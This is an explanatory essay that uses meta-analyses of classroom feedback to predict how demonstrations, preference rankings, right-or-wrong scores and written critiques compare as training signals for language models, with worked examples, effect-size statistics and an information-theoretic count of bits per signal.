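# What research on classroom feedback predicts about demonstrations, rankings and critiques for training models

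## What are demonstrations, rankings and critiques, and what are their classroom counterparts?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Its developers then train it to answer questions well, a stage they call post-training. At this stage, people can write good answers for the model to imitate (demonstrations), mark the better of two answers (preference labels, also called pairwise rankings), or describe what is wrong with an answer (critiques). The usual recipe, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts with demonstrations and then uses preference labels. More recently, developers have added automatic right-or-wrong scores on problems with checkable answers. Critiques are plentiful because users often correct chatbots. But the standard training signal is still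 a single score or label per answer, as Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*.

Teachers choose between similar options every day, and education researchers have compared the results in hundreds of studies. *Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2008) defines formative feedback as information given to learners to change their thinking or behaviour and so improve learning. If pupils gain more from an explanation than from a tick or a cross, models might too. Machine-learning experiments can test this prediction, provided the kinds of feedback used in classrooms correspond to those used in training, which they do only in part.

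### One wrong answer, four signals

Here is a short problem. A train ticket costs £40. The price rises by 10%, and a railcard then takes 25% off the new price. How much does the passenger pay?

A model answers: "10% of 40 is 4, so the new price is £44. 25% of 40 is 10. 44 − 10 = 34, so the passenger pays £34." The first step is correct, but the second takes a quarter of the old price instead of the new one. The right answer is £33.

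A demonstration is a complete good answer, such as "10% of 40 is 4, so the new price is £44. A quarter of 44 is 11. 44 − 11 = 33, so the passenger pays £33." Its writer doesn't need to have seen the model's attempt, and usually hasn't.

A right-or-wrong score for the attempt is just the number 0.

A preference label needs a second answer. Suppose the model's other try was: "Up 10% and down 25% makes down 15%. 15% of 40 is 6, so the passenger pays £34." This reaches the same wrong total with worse reasoning, and a judge picks the first answer. The label records only that choice, so it doesn't show that both answers were wrong. Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Let Me Teach You*, which adapts education's models of feedback to language models, that a comparison reveals little about the quality of either answer or how to improve it.

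A critique might read: "Your new price of £44 is right. But the railcard takes 25% off £44, and you took 25% of £40. Find a quarter of 44 and subtract that." This critique identifies the mistake, explains it and suggests a fix. Many critiques do less, such as "check your percentages".

### How each signal changes a model

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a quantity that developers choose. Calculus gives the direction in which to nudge each weight, and one small nudge to all the weights is a gradient step. Every signal above can change the model only by being turned into gradient steps.

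For demonstrations the method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, write its loss as the average over all demonstrations of

loss = −log π(y | x)

where x is the question, y is the demonstrated answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model would write exactly that answer. This probability is a product, one factor per token, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Say that after the words "A quarter of" the model gives "40" a probability of 0.7 and "44" only 0.2. The term for "44" is then −log 0.2, or about 1.61. If training lifts the 0.2 to 0.5, the term drops to 0.69. The same thing goes on at every token of the answer. The question's own tokens don't count: developers mask them out, Lambert explains, so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions.

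A preference label contains no text to imitate, so the usual route runs through a second model. This reward model takes in a question and an answer and puts out one number. Developers commonly build it from a language model by adding a small final layer that produces the number. They then train it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If the two answers get scores r(A) and r(B), then

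P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the judge's choice. If the reward model had scored the first ticket answer one point lower than the other, the formula would have given the judge's choice a probability of 0.27, and the loss would have been 1.31. A gradient step then raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. After training on many thousands of labels, the reward model can score answers that no person has judged.

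The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them. The scale therefore has no pass mark, and both wrong ticket answers could score high as long as the first scores higher. Direct preference optimisation, the method that Raghavendra and colleagues mainly use, does without a separate reward model and applies a similar formula to the language model itself. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model.

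A score, whether from a reward model or from an automatic checker, changes the language model through reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes answers, a program scores them, and the weights move by a rule that Lambert reduces to two factors:

change in weights ∝ score × (direction that makes this answer more likely)

A positive score makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Developers usually subtract an average score first. Suppose the model tries the ticket problem four times and gets it right once. The average is 0.25, so the right answer counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all four tries fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of training is called "on-policy" because the model trains on answers it has just produced. The score usually applies to the whole answer, so a −0.25 also makes the correct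 first step, £44, a little less likely. A process reward model avoids this by scoring each step separately, but a person or another system has to label the steps.

Critiques must be converted before they can be used for training, because a critique is neither an answer nor a number. Song and colleagues develop both basic ways to do this.

One is to have the model revise its answer and then train it to imitate the revision. The model gets the question, its own wrong answer and the critique, and writes a second answer, ideally £33. The update then makes this second answer more likely given the question alone. This in effect turns the critique into a demonstration in the model's own words. It is a form of self-distillation, which trains a model to answer unaided as it does when it can see feedback or a solution. The simplest version keeps only the correct revisions and runs SFT on them. Song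 and colleagues instead weight each revision by its score minus the average score of the first attempts, so training can make a revision that is still wrong less likely.

The other way is to train on the critique. Given the question and the wrong answer, the model learns to predict the critique token by token, much as in SFT. A failed attempt that would have earned only a reward of 0 now adds a loss term for every token of the critique. This loss doesn't directly make the correct answer, "£33", more likely. The method assumes that to predict "the railcard takes 25% off £44", the model must form some internal representation of the mistake, which should help it answer. The trained model can also critique its own answers when nobody else is there to do it.

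### The classroom vocabulary

Education researchers mostly treat feedback as a response to a learner's attempt. Shute divides it into verification, the judgement of whether an answer is correct, and elaboration, any further cue that guides the learner towards a correct one. A finer division is now standard (van der Kleij, Eggen and colleagues, 2012, *Effects of feedback in a computer-based assessment for learning*). Verdict feedback ("knowledge of results") gives only the judgement, such as "wrong". Correct-answer feedback ("knowledge of correct response") gives the answer, such as "the answer is £33". Elaborated feedback adds an explanation, a worked solution or a pointer to study material. *Effects of computer-based feedback on lower- and higher-order learning outcomes* (Mertens, Finn and Lindner, 2022) also includes answer-until-correct feedback, in which the pupil keeps trying until the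 answer is right.

*The Impact of Computer-Based Feedback Strategies on Students' Learning* divides elaborated feedback into explanations, hints and worked examples. A worked example shows pupils a problem and its full solution, step by step. Teachers often hand one out before pupils try anything, though it can also follow a mistake. A grade is a mark for a whole piece of work, such as 6 out of 10, which pupils often compare with their classmates' marks.

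| Classroom kind | In the ticket problem | Nearest training signal | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | Full solution to study, usually before an attempt | Demonstration, used in SFT | Close |
| Correct-answer feedback | "It's £33", after an attempt | Demonstration | Loose: different timing, and often only the final answer |
| Verdict feedback | "Wrong" | Right-or-wrong score, used in RL | Close in content |
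| Grade | "6 out of 10" | Reward-model score | Loose: a grade often implies a comparison with classmates |
| Class ranking | "18th out of 30" | Preference label | Very loose: a ranking compares pupils, a label compares answers |
| Elaborated feedback | "The 25% comes off £44, not £40" | Critique | Close in content, but a model needs a method for learning from it |

Of the three terms, "ranking" is the most likely to mislead. A preference label compares two answers to the same question, typically both from the model being trained, whereas a class ranking compares one pupil's work with everyone else's. The classroom equivalent of a preference label would be a teacher who reads two drafts by the same pupil and says only which is better. Studies of grades and class position are therefore only indirect evidence about preference labels.

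Demonstrations differ from correct-answer feedback in timing, because correct-answer feedback follows an attempt. The attempt seems to matter. *Supporting comprehension*, drawing on an older meta-analysis, reports that feedback helps only when students have had a chance to test themselves before they see the answer. SFT involves no such attempt. The model does guess at every token, since the loss depends on the probabilities it had assigned beforehand, but it makes each guess with all the earlier words of the correct solution already in place. It never has to work through the whole problem on its own, which is where the ticket mistake happened.

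### Reading an effect size

Classroom studies use different tests, so researchers convert their results to a common unit. The effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose pupils who get explanations average 65 marks and pupils who get none average 60. If the standard deviation in both groups is 10 marks, d = (65 − 60) / 10 = 0.5. If it were 20 marks, the same five-mark difference would give a d of 0.25. When the groups' standard deviations differ, researchers pool them, giving the larger group more weight. A similar measure, g, includes a correction for small samples.

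If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 puts the average pupil in the explanation group above about 69% of the other group. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 994 effects of feedback in education and found an average of 0.55, or 0.48 after removing 35 extreme values. The average was 0.42 in studies with a control group and 0.63 in studies that tested the same people before and after feedback, where the gain can include whatever else they learned in between. Individual effects also vary widely. The 70 effects in *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students’ learning outcomes* (2015) ranged from −0.78, where the feedback group did worse than its comparison group, to 2.29. Results also depend on the test, because remembering a corrected answer is easier than transfer, which means doing better on problems that differ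 from those on which the feedback was given.

Machine-learning papers rarely report anything like d. They typically give the percentage of test questions a model gets right, and there is no group of pupils whose spread of scores could serve as the unit. So classroom research can predict which kind of feedback should work better, and perhaps on what sort of test, but not by how many percentage points.

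### Where pupils and models part ways

Pupils have motives and self-esteem, and someone who reads "wrong" for the fifth time may give up. Shute reports that feedback which learners take as critical or controlling often thwarts their efforts to improve, and that marks showing a pupil's standing among peers tend to impede learning. In the data of Wisniewski and colleagues, 21% of the effects on motivation were negative, and 86% of the interventions behind those were rewards or punishments with little information in them. Pupils can also choose not to read feedback. Among 152 Dutch students whom van der Kleij and colleagues followed, those with better attitudes and stronger motivation spent longer on it. Borges and colleagues leave motives and emotions out of their framework because they see no current equivalent in language models. When a bare verdict teaches pupils little, the cause may be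 lack of information, discouragement, or both. Only the lack of information should carry over to a model, so classroom results could make scores look worse for models than they are.

A model, unlike a pupil, cannot skip the feedback. Once developers put a signal into the loss, the weights move, whether or not the model has understood anything. The demonstration makes "44" more likely in that particular sentence, but the size of the gradient step doesn't determine whether the model will apply a second percentage to the new amount in a problem about house prices. A pupil who understands the critique can use it on the next problem, and one who reads only "wrong" can still go back and look for the mistake, even though the verdict doesn't identify it. In basic RL, a score of 0 doesn't prompt the model to search for its mistake.

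Models also train on far more examples than any pupil gets from a teacher. The practice test in the Dutch study had 30 questions. By Lambert's account, Tülu 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, trained on roughly a million demonstrations and a million preference pairs, and then used RL on about 10,000 problems. A signal that is weak on each example may add up to a lot over a million of them. Even if explanations reliably work better than verdicts over 30 questions, enough verdicts might still train the better model.

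## Which kinds of classroom feedback teach the most?

In most of the classroom research, explanations teach more than verdicts. The size of the advantage varies a lot between reviews, though, and one large review has the order reversed. These reviews are meta-analyses, which average the effect sizes from many separate studies and give more weight to the more precise ones.

### Verdicts, correct answers and explanations

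*Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students’ learning outcomes*, by Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen, is the meta-analysis that best fits the question. It covers programs that respond to each answer a student gives. The average effect size was 0.05 for telling students only whether their answer was right, 0.32 for giving the correct answer and 0.49 for elaborated feedback, such as an explanation. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.05 puts the average student above 52% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the feedback had no effect.

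Van der Kleij and her co-authors found more than 1,600 studies and kept only the 40 that compared kinds of feedback directly and met their standard of quality, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news site. Most of the 40 tested university students. In some, students who were told only that their answers were wrong did worse later than students who got no feedback. The researchers suspect that students click on other options without thinking until the program accepts one.

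Elaborated feedback differed greatly between studies. Some showed students a whole maths problem worked out step by step, while others only suggested a procedure to try or asked whether the student had ever solved anything similar. So 0.49 is an average over very different messages, and their effects also varied widely. Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen also found larger effects in mathematics than in languages, science or social science, and smaller ones in primary and high schools. Elaborated feedback had the greatest advantage on higher-order outcomes, meaning tests where students have to apply what they learned and can't simply recall it.

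A newer meta-analysis, published by Cai and colleagues in 2023, covers feedback in tutoring software, virtual reality and learning games. According to EdCentral, a digest of education research, it draws on 182 effects from 61 studies, most of them published between 2010 and 2021, so at least some of its evidence is new. Clearing House Unterricht's *Lernen in technologiegestützten Lernumgebungen* (2026), a German review for teachers, gives the results by kind of feedback. The average effect was 0.23 for telling learners whether they were right (7 studies), 0.36 for giving the correct answer (12 studies) and 0.69 for explaining why an answer was right or wrong (14 studies). It was 0.52 for metacognitive feedback, which gets learners to monitor how they are learning.

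The kinds of feedback rank in the same order as in 2015. But in the 2015 figures, more than half of the difference between a verdict and an explanation comes from giving the correct answer, while in the 2023 figures most of it comes from adding the explanation.

### How to rank kinds of feedback that nobody compared

Averages like these can combine results measured against different baselines. Some of the studies that Cai and colleagues pooled compared feedback with no feedback, and others compared it with a different kind of feedback. An explanation with an effect of 0.5 relative to no feedback is less effective than one with an effect of 0.5 relative to giving the correct answer, but both can enter the average as 0.5.

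A network meta-analysis avoids this by keeping track of which groups each experiment compared. Here is how it works, with invented numbers. Suppose one set of experiments finds that explanations beat no feedback by 0.60, and another set finds that correct answers beat no feedback by 0.35. Even if no experiment pits explanations against correct answers, subtraction gives an estimate:

explanation against correct answer = 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25

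This estimate is shakier than the two it comes from, because their errors combine. If each has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.10, the difference has one of √(0.10² + 0.10²), or about 0.14. Now suppose a third set of experiments does compare the two directly and finds a lead of 0.15, again with a standard error of 0.10. The method weights each estimate by one over its squared error, which is 100 for the direct route and 50 for the indirect one:

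(100 × 0.15 + 50 × 0.25) / 150 ≈ 0.18

Software does this for every pair of treatments at once, then estimates how likely each one is to rank first. The subtraction is only valid if the sets of experiments are otherwise similar. If the explanation studies used undergraduates and the correct-answer studies used ten-year-olds, part of that 0.25 would be due to age.

Mertens and colleagues applied the method to 163 effects from 77 experiments. Elaborated feedback was most likely to rank first on both recall and transfer. Verdict feedback had the smallest effect on both. Correct-answer and answer-until-correct feedback fell in between, with small to large effects. A ranking doesn't measure the size of the gaps, so a treatment can be very likely to come first and still be only slightly better than the next one. But this analysis does remove the worry that the three-step order comes only from mismatched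 control groups.

*The Impact of Computer-Based Feedback Strategies on Students' Learning*, a second network meta-analysis, splits up the broad elaborated category. It covers 117 effects from 46 studies of high-school, university and adult learners. Explanations and worked examples produced significant gains. Hints, cues and guidance on their own did not, though they may have an effect that was too small or too uneven to detect. Among learners who began with little knowledge of the subject, only explanations had a significant effect. The strategy that seemed best overall combined explanations with letting learners try again until they were right, which is fairly close to having a model revise its answer after a critique.

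If the split holds for models, "the 25% comes off £44, and you took it off £40" should teach a model much more than "check your percentages", even though both are critiques.

### Where the 0.99 comes from

Wisniewski and colleagues found an effect of 0.99 for what they call high-information feedback. Their categories go back to *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007), probably the most influential paper on the subject. Hattie and Timperley argued that useful feedback tells learners where they are going, how they are doing and what to do next, and that it can do so at four levels. For the ticket problem, feedback on the task would be "wrong, it's £33". Feedback on the process would be "take the second percentage off the new price". Feedback on self-regulation might be "before you work out a percentage, ask yourself what it is a percentage of". Feedback on the self is praise such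 as "you're good at this", which has little effect on achievement.

Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie pooled 435 studies with about 61,000 participants. To compare kinds of feedback, they sorted effects into three groups:

| Kind of feedback | Number of effects | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| Corrective | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
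| High-information | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 |

These groups don't match the division into verdict, correct answer and explanation. Corrective feedback includes both "wrong" and "it's £33", and can include showing learners how to perform a skill better. Feedback counted as high-information only if it included all that and also helped learners regulate themselves, by monitoring their attention, emotions or motivation as they worked. By that definition, the critique of the ticket answer is only corrective. But when Wisniewski and colleagues discuss the result, they describe high-information feedback as helping students see what mistakes they made, why they made them and how to avoid them next time, and the critique does at least some of that. Because the two descriptions differ, it would be unwise to treat 0.99 as the effect of an explanation.

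The strict definition is probably one reason why so few effects qualified. Another is that the authors coded the studies from their abstracts, which often leave out what the feedback consisted of. Only 319 of the 959 effects left after removing extreme values appear in the comparison by kind. The authors also analysed study design separately from kind of feedback. If high-information studies more often tested the same pupils before and after, with no control group, part of the 0.99 would come from the design. The comparison still supports the looser finding that feedback with more information in it tends to go with larger gains.

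### How much to trust the averages

A meta-analytic average means most when the studies roughly agree, and these don't. The usual check is a statistic called Q. It takes each effect's distance from the average, measures that distance against the study's own margin of error, squares it and adds up the results. If the studies differed only by chance, Q would come out near the number of effects minus one, here 958. Wisniewski and colleagues got 5,771. The share of the variation that chance can't account for, known as I², is therefore

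(5,771 − 958) / 5,771 ≈ 83%

Sorting the effects by kind of feedback barely reduced the figure, which was still 81% within the three groups. Knowing the kind of feedback improves a guess about the average study, but it leaves most of the differences between studies unexplained. A single experiment, with pupils or models, could therefore find that a verdict teaches more than an explanation without contradicting the averages.

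Some studies with disappointing results also appear to have gone unpublished. Results from small studies vary more than those from large ones, but they should fall evenly on both sides of the average. In journal articles, they skewed towards high effects. The authors detected no such skew in dissertations, which students write up whatever they find, but they were less likely to detect one because they had only 116 effects from dissertations, compared with 843 from journals. The average effect was 0.49 in journals and 0.36 in dissertations. The before-and-after studies, which had a higher average, raise the overall figure further.

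Some of the extreme values were not credible. An older meta-analysis of music as a reward for learning had taken four effect sizes from one small study, the largest being 11.98. An effect that large would put the average pupil rewarded with music about twelve standard deviations above the comparison group's average. Wisniewski and colleagues could not reproduce the calculation and got no reply when they wrote to its author.

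The estimated average effect of feedback has also shrunk as the counting has become more careful. Hattie and Timperley put it at 0.79, about twice the average effect of everything schools do. They averaged earlier meta-analyses, so a study that appeared in several of them could count several times. Their table lists 13 averages, from 1.24 down to 0.12, with a plain mean of about 0.53, so the 0.79 must rest on some other weighting or a longer list. When Hattie and his later co-authors reanalyzed the individual studies, they got 0.48. They attributed most of the drop to leaving out studies that lacked the necessary statistics, took place outside education or didn't measure learning.

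Newman, Kwan and colleagues used even stricter criteria in a 2021 review for the EPPI Centre, a London research group that specialises in systematic reviews. They included only studies since 2000 that tested feedback alone on pupils aged 5 to 18. They found 51, with about 14,400 pupils in total, and 40 of these assigned pupils to groups at random. The pooled effect of the studies with low or moderate risk of bias was 0.17, far below 0.79. Some comparison groups had normal lessons, which presumably included some feedback, so 0.17 may understate the gain over no feedback.

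Another weakness is that much of the evidence is old. Half of the effects that Wisniewski and colleagues used date from 1985 or earlier, and only 15% come from the 15 years before their review.

Most of these problems inflate the measured effects of every kind of feedback. Journal editors who prefer positive results will prefer them for both verdicts and explanations, and before-and-after designs exaggerate the effects of both. So the order of the kinds of feedback, from most to least effective, is more reliable than the effect sizes, and the comparison with models depends only on that order.

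### When the order fails

The ranking of feedback types by effect is also uncertain. *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors* (Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) combined 116 digital feedback interventions and found an average effect of 0.41. Simple feedback, such as a verdict, had the largest effect, at 0.64. The most elaborate kind, such as the correct answer plus an explanation, had the smallest, at 0.21.

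| Meta-analysis | Verdict | Correct answer | Elaborated feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Cai and colleagues, from Clearing House Unterricht | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.69 (explanations) |
| Brummer and colleagues | 0.64 | In between | 0.21 |

Brummer and colleagues give possible reasons why their review found the reverse of the others. They mixed simple and complex learning outcomes and included social and physical skills. They also suggest that long feedback may give learners more than they can process.

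The choice of control group may also matter. Interventions in their collection had an average effect of 0.61 when compared with no feedback and 0.27 when compared with some feedback. A study of explanations can naturally use right-or-wrong verdicts as its control, while a study of verdicts usually compares them with no feedback. If elaborate feedback was more often compared with other feedback, that alone would lower its average. Their later analysis did account for the type of control group. The best single predictor of the effect was then whether the feedback addressed the task, the process or something else, and adding the feedback's level of detail did not improve the fit. This weakens the case that simpler feedback teaches more, but it doesn't show that elaborate feedback does.

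A recent experiment shows how hard it is to measure the difference between verdicts and more detailed feedback in a single classroom study. Töllner, Kuhl and Besser, in *Feedback complexities interact with prior knowledge* (2026), randomly assigned 190 German seventh-graders to four groups for 26 problems on adding fractions. The groups got no feedback, verdicts, the calculation steps, or a conceptual explanation with pictures of why the steps work. On a 20-question test afterwards, the average scores were 6.3 with no feedback, 11.6 with verdicts, 11.4 with steps and 12.4 with the conceptual explanation. With prior knowledge taken into account, only the steps and explanation groups did significantly better than the group without feedback. But neither did significantly better than the verdict group. The verdict group's results varied so much that its five-point lead over no feedback could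 have been chance.

This result is only weak evidence that verdicts and explanations teach equally well. The authors had calculated that they needed 328 pupils. Every pupil in the three feedback groups also saw the correct solution after a second wrong attempt, so the "verdict" group got answers as well as verdicts. And the test stayed close to the practice problems. Half of its questions were identical to pretest questions, and the others changed only the numbers.

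The clearest result was that pupils who started far behind finished about level with the rest when they received conceptual feedback. In that group, each extra point on the pretest was associated with only 0.01 extra points at the end, compared with about 0.62 in the group without feedback. Hattie and Timperley had argued that feedback works best on a faulty interpretation and does little for someone who has no grasp of the material. Both can be true, because these pupils had studied fractions the year before and so had existing ideas for the explanation to correct.

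### Does the lead grow on new problems?

Explanations should matter most on transfer, because they can apply to new problems as well as the original one. A pupil who learns that the ticket costs £33 can answer the same question next week, but that answer doesn't help with a house whose price rises by 10% and then falls by 25%. "Take the second percentage off the new amount" helps with both. The main evidence for this argument is the larger lead that explanations had on higher-order outcomes in the 2015 meta-analysis.

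Individual experiments give it less support. In *Beyond right or wrong*, students took multiple-choice tests with one of three kinds of feedback and then answered new questions, some similar to the originals (near transfer) and some less similar (far transfer). They scored 51.3% on items where the feedback had shown only whether their answer was right or wrong, 56.3% where it dealt with the answer options and 59.4% where it explained the underlying concept. The scores were in the expected order, but the advantage of the better feedback was about the same on near and far questions, and the difference was not significant.

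*Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation* compared two kinds of feedback, explanations and correct answers, for students learning concepts from descriptions of made-up experiments. Students who got explanations did better at applying the concepts to new scenarios, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations (converted from the reported statistic). They also did better on the other questions. The benefit of explanations therefore extends to new cases, but the experiment gives no particular reason to think it is larger there.

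The meta-analysis *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (2026) found only small transfer from automated feedback on students' texts to new writing tasks, and no significant effect of feedback from ChatGPT.

### Predictions for models

For models, the classroom results suggest four predictions. They apply when each kind of signal covers the same questions.

1. Right-or-wrong scores should teach a model least.
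2. Correct answers should teach it more than scores do.
3. Critiques that explain the mistake should teach it most, and vague critiques should do much less well.
4. The lead of critiques should be largest on problems unlike those in training.

The finding that verdicts rank low has the best support, from two conventional meta-analyses and one network meta-analysis, with Brummer and colleagues as the main exception. It is reasonably certain that explanations teach more than correct answers, but very uncertain how much more. The prediction about transfer has the weakest support. It rests largely on one meta-analysis, and at least one experiment looked for the pattern and didn't find it.

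Demonstrations are hard to rank. Education researchers often count a worked solution as elaborated feedback, so a demonstration should teach more than the bare answer "£33" and might teach almost as much as a critique. Classroom research predicts a clear gap between scores and critiques but a much narrower one between demonstrations and critiques. It doesn't show where a preference label would rank.

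The classroom figures may also understate how much an explanation could help a model. *Advancing feedback research in educational psychology* (Daumiller and Meyer, 2026) describes several stages that feedback must pass through before it changes anything: learners must notice it, read it, make sense of it, accept it and act on it. A long explanation can fail at any of these stages, and a pupil who skips it learns only whether the answer was right. Most of these stages don't apply to a model in training, though it still has to make sense of the critique.

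## How much information does each kind of feedback carry?

Explanations may teach more than verdicts simply because there is more in them. Information theory, the mathematics of messages, puts a number on "more". Its unit is the bit. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. In general, a message that had probability p carries

information = −log₂ p bits

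A message with a probability of 1/2 carries one bit of information, a message with a probability of 1/8 carries three bits, and a message that was certain to come carries none. Entropy is the average information of all possible messages, weighted by their probabilities.

### Verdicts and correct answers

Suppose a pupil guesses blindly on a four-option question. The verdict "right" has a probability of 1/4 and carries 2 bits. "Wrong" has a probability of 3/4 and carries only 0.415 bits, since three options are still open. On average, the verdict carries

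(1/4 × 2) + (3/4 × 0.415) = 0.81 bits

The correct answer always carries 2 bits, because it identifies one of four options. That is about two and a half times as much information as a right-or-wrong verdict carries.

The gap grows quickly when the question is open-ended. A pupil with no idea how to solve the ticket problem might think every whole number of pounds from 1 to 64 equally likely. Being told "£33" then carries 6 bits, while being told whether one guess is right carries about an eighth of a bit.

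| Equally likely answers | Verdict on one guess (bits, on average) | Correct answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 2 |
| 64 | 0.12 | 6 |
| 1,024 | 0.011 | 10 |

Most pupils know something. If they get half of such questions right, each verdict carries one bit of information, the most it can carry. Verdicts carry very little information when the learner nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

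The blog essay *bits per sample* applies the same reasoning to language models. An untrained model continuing "The sky is" chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens. Seeing "blue" gives it about 16.6 bits, while a right-or-wrong verdict on a random guess gives it about 0.0002. In the essay, verdicts also carry more information than correct answers once the model succeeds more than half the time, but this compares the information in one particular answer with the average information in a verdict. Anyone who learns the right answer also learns whether their guess was right, so on average the answer carries at least as much information as the verdict.

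A pupil can receive information without learning from it. A pupil who clicks on one option after another until the program accepts one has received the same 2 bits as a pupil who was told the answer. But Van der Kleij and her co-authors suspected that this kind of thoughtless clicking was the reason verdicts had poor results.

### One score per attempt

In reinforcement learning (RL), an episode is one complete attempt and its score. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI lab Thinking Machines, argues that an episode with a pass-or-fail score provides at most about one bit of information. An RL update multiplies the score by a direction that depends only on the model and what it wrote. Only the score depends on which answers are good, so the update can't contain more information about which answers are good than the score does, even if it changes billions of weights.

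Feedback on which answers are good gives a model information about the goal. In one of the lab's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems. At no more than one bit per attempt, it received at most about 320,000 bits. At the same rate, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero received less than a megabyte from 5.3 million training episodes.

If RL delivers so little information, a model should need few trainable weights to learn it. The lab tested this with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In RL on maths problems, even the smallest version, with about 3 million trainable weights, did as well as training all 8 billion. In supervised learning, small versions fell behind once the dataset was too big for them. The one-bit limit applies only to this family of algorithms, though. A method that also trains the model to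 predict what it observes, such as the text of a critique, could extract more from each episode.

Episodes have become very long. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that reasoning models were writing more than 10,000 tokens for each score, which works out to less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. On tasks that take a person an hour or more, the figure could be less than one bit per million tokens. Pre-training, in which a model predicts ordinary text, offers about 3 bits per token by the same estimate. Partial credit would help somewhat. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but a model could probably use only a few of them, according to the essay.

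### Preference labels and the people who give them

A preference label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. A full ranking of four answers has 24 possible orders, so it carries at most 4.6 bits (log₂ 24). A ranking of nine answers has 362,880 possible orders and carries at most 18.5 bits. Developers can split the first ranking into 6 pairwise labels and the second into 36, but some of these labels follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C, so the label on A and C adds no information.

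Labellers also make mistakes. Suppose they pick the better answer 73% of the time, and that either answer is equally likely to be the better one. The label's entropy is still one bit, but some of that is error. To find the information about the goal, subtract the entropy that would remain if the better answer were already known:

1 − [0.73 × 0.454 + 0.27 × 1.889] = 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 bits

It would take more than six such labels to match one perfect one.

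Researchers can rarely check labels against the truth, so they usually measure how often people agree with each other. For *TaP* (2025), annotators compared pairs of answers to 300 prompts and agreed nearly 80% of the time. Agreement was only 56% in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people rated each of 400 pairs of replies from AI caregivers to people with dementia. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.52 overall and 0.78 on an easier set of comparisons.

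Agreement between two people understates how often each is right, because one mistake is enough to make them disagree. If each labeller is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

So 73% agreement would mean that each labeller is right about 84% of the time and that a label carries 0.36 bits, more than twice the earlier figure. By the same formula, 80% agreement gives 0.49 bits and 56% gives 0.09. These conversions are rough because they assume that one answer really is better, which is doubtful for persuasiveness, and that labellers don't share a bias. If two labellers both favour longer answers, for example, they will agree more often, but their labels won't be more accurate.

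The same caution applies to AI judges. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the human rate, but models that learned from similar text may make similar mistakes.

### Why some pairs tell more than others

If a judge has to choose between two identical answers, the label is a coin toss, so it has a full bit of entropy but carries no information about quality. A label comparing an excellent answer with a terrible one also carries almost no information, because the result is nearly certain beforehand. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

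They make the point precise with Fisher information, a measure of how tightly data pin down an unknown number. In the simplest case, an answer's quality depends on one feature, such as how clearly it explains a step, and the reward model has to learn how much weight to give it. A label's Fisher information about that weight is

d² × p × (1 − p)

where d is how much the two answers differ in the feature and p is the probability that the judge prefers the first. If the true weight is 1, d is also the gap between their scores, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives p:

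| Gap in score | Probability that the better answer wins | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The most useful pairs differ clearly, but not so much that the result is certain in advance. The formula predicts a 73% success rate when attentive labellers compare two answers one point apart (second row), so that rate needn't mean the labellers were careless.

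*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that chooses informative pairs of answers for a judge to compare. For each prompt, a Google DeepMind model wrote 16 answers. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model then predicted the judge's choice for every possible pair, and the method requested a label for the pair on which their predictions varied most. When the task was to say whether a comment was positive or negative, the least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most useful was "positive" and "Neutral."

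With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched standard training on 200,000. Choosing the pairs accounts for only part of the gain, because the method also updated the model continually and collected labels on its current answers. The labels came from a larger reward model trained on human choices, so the reduction could differ with human labellers. Asghari and colleagues also extrapolate to a thousandfold reduction in labels at a million labels.

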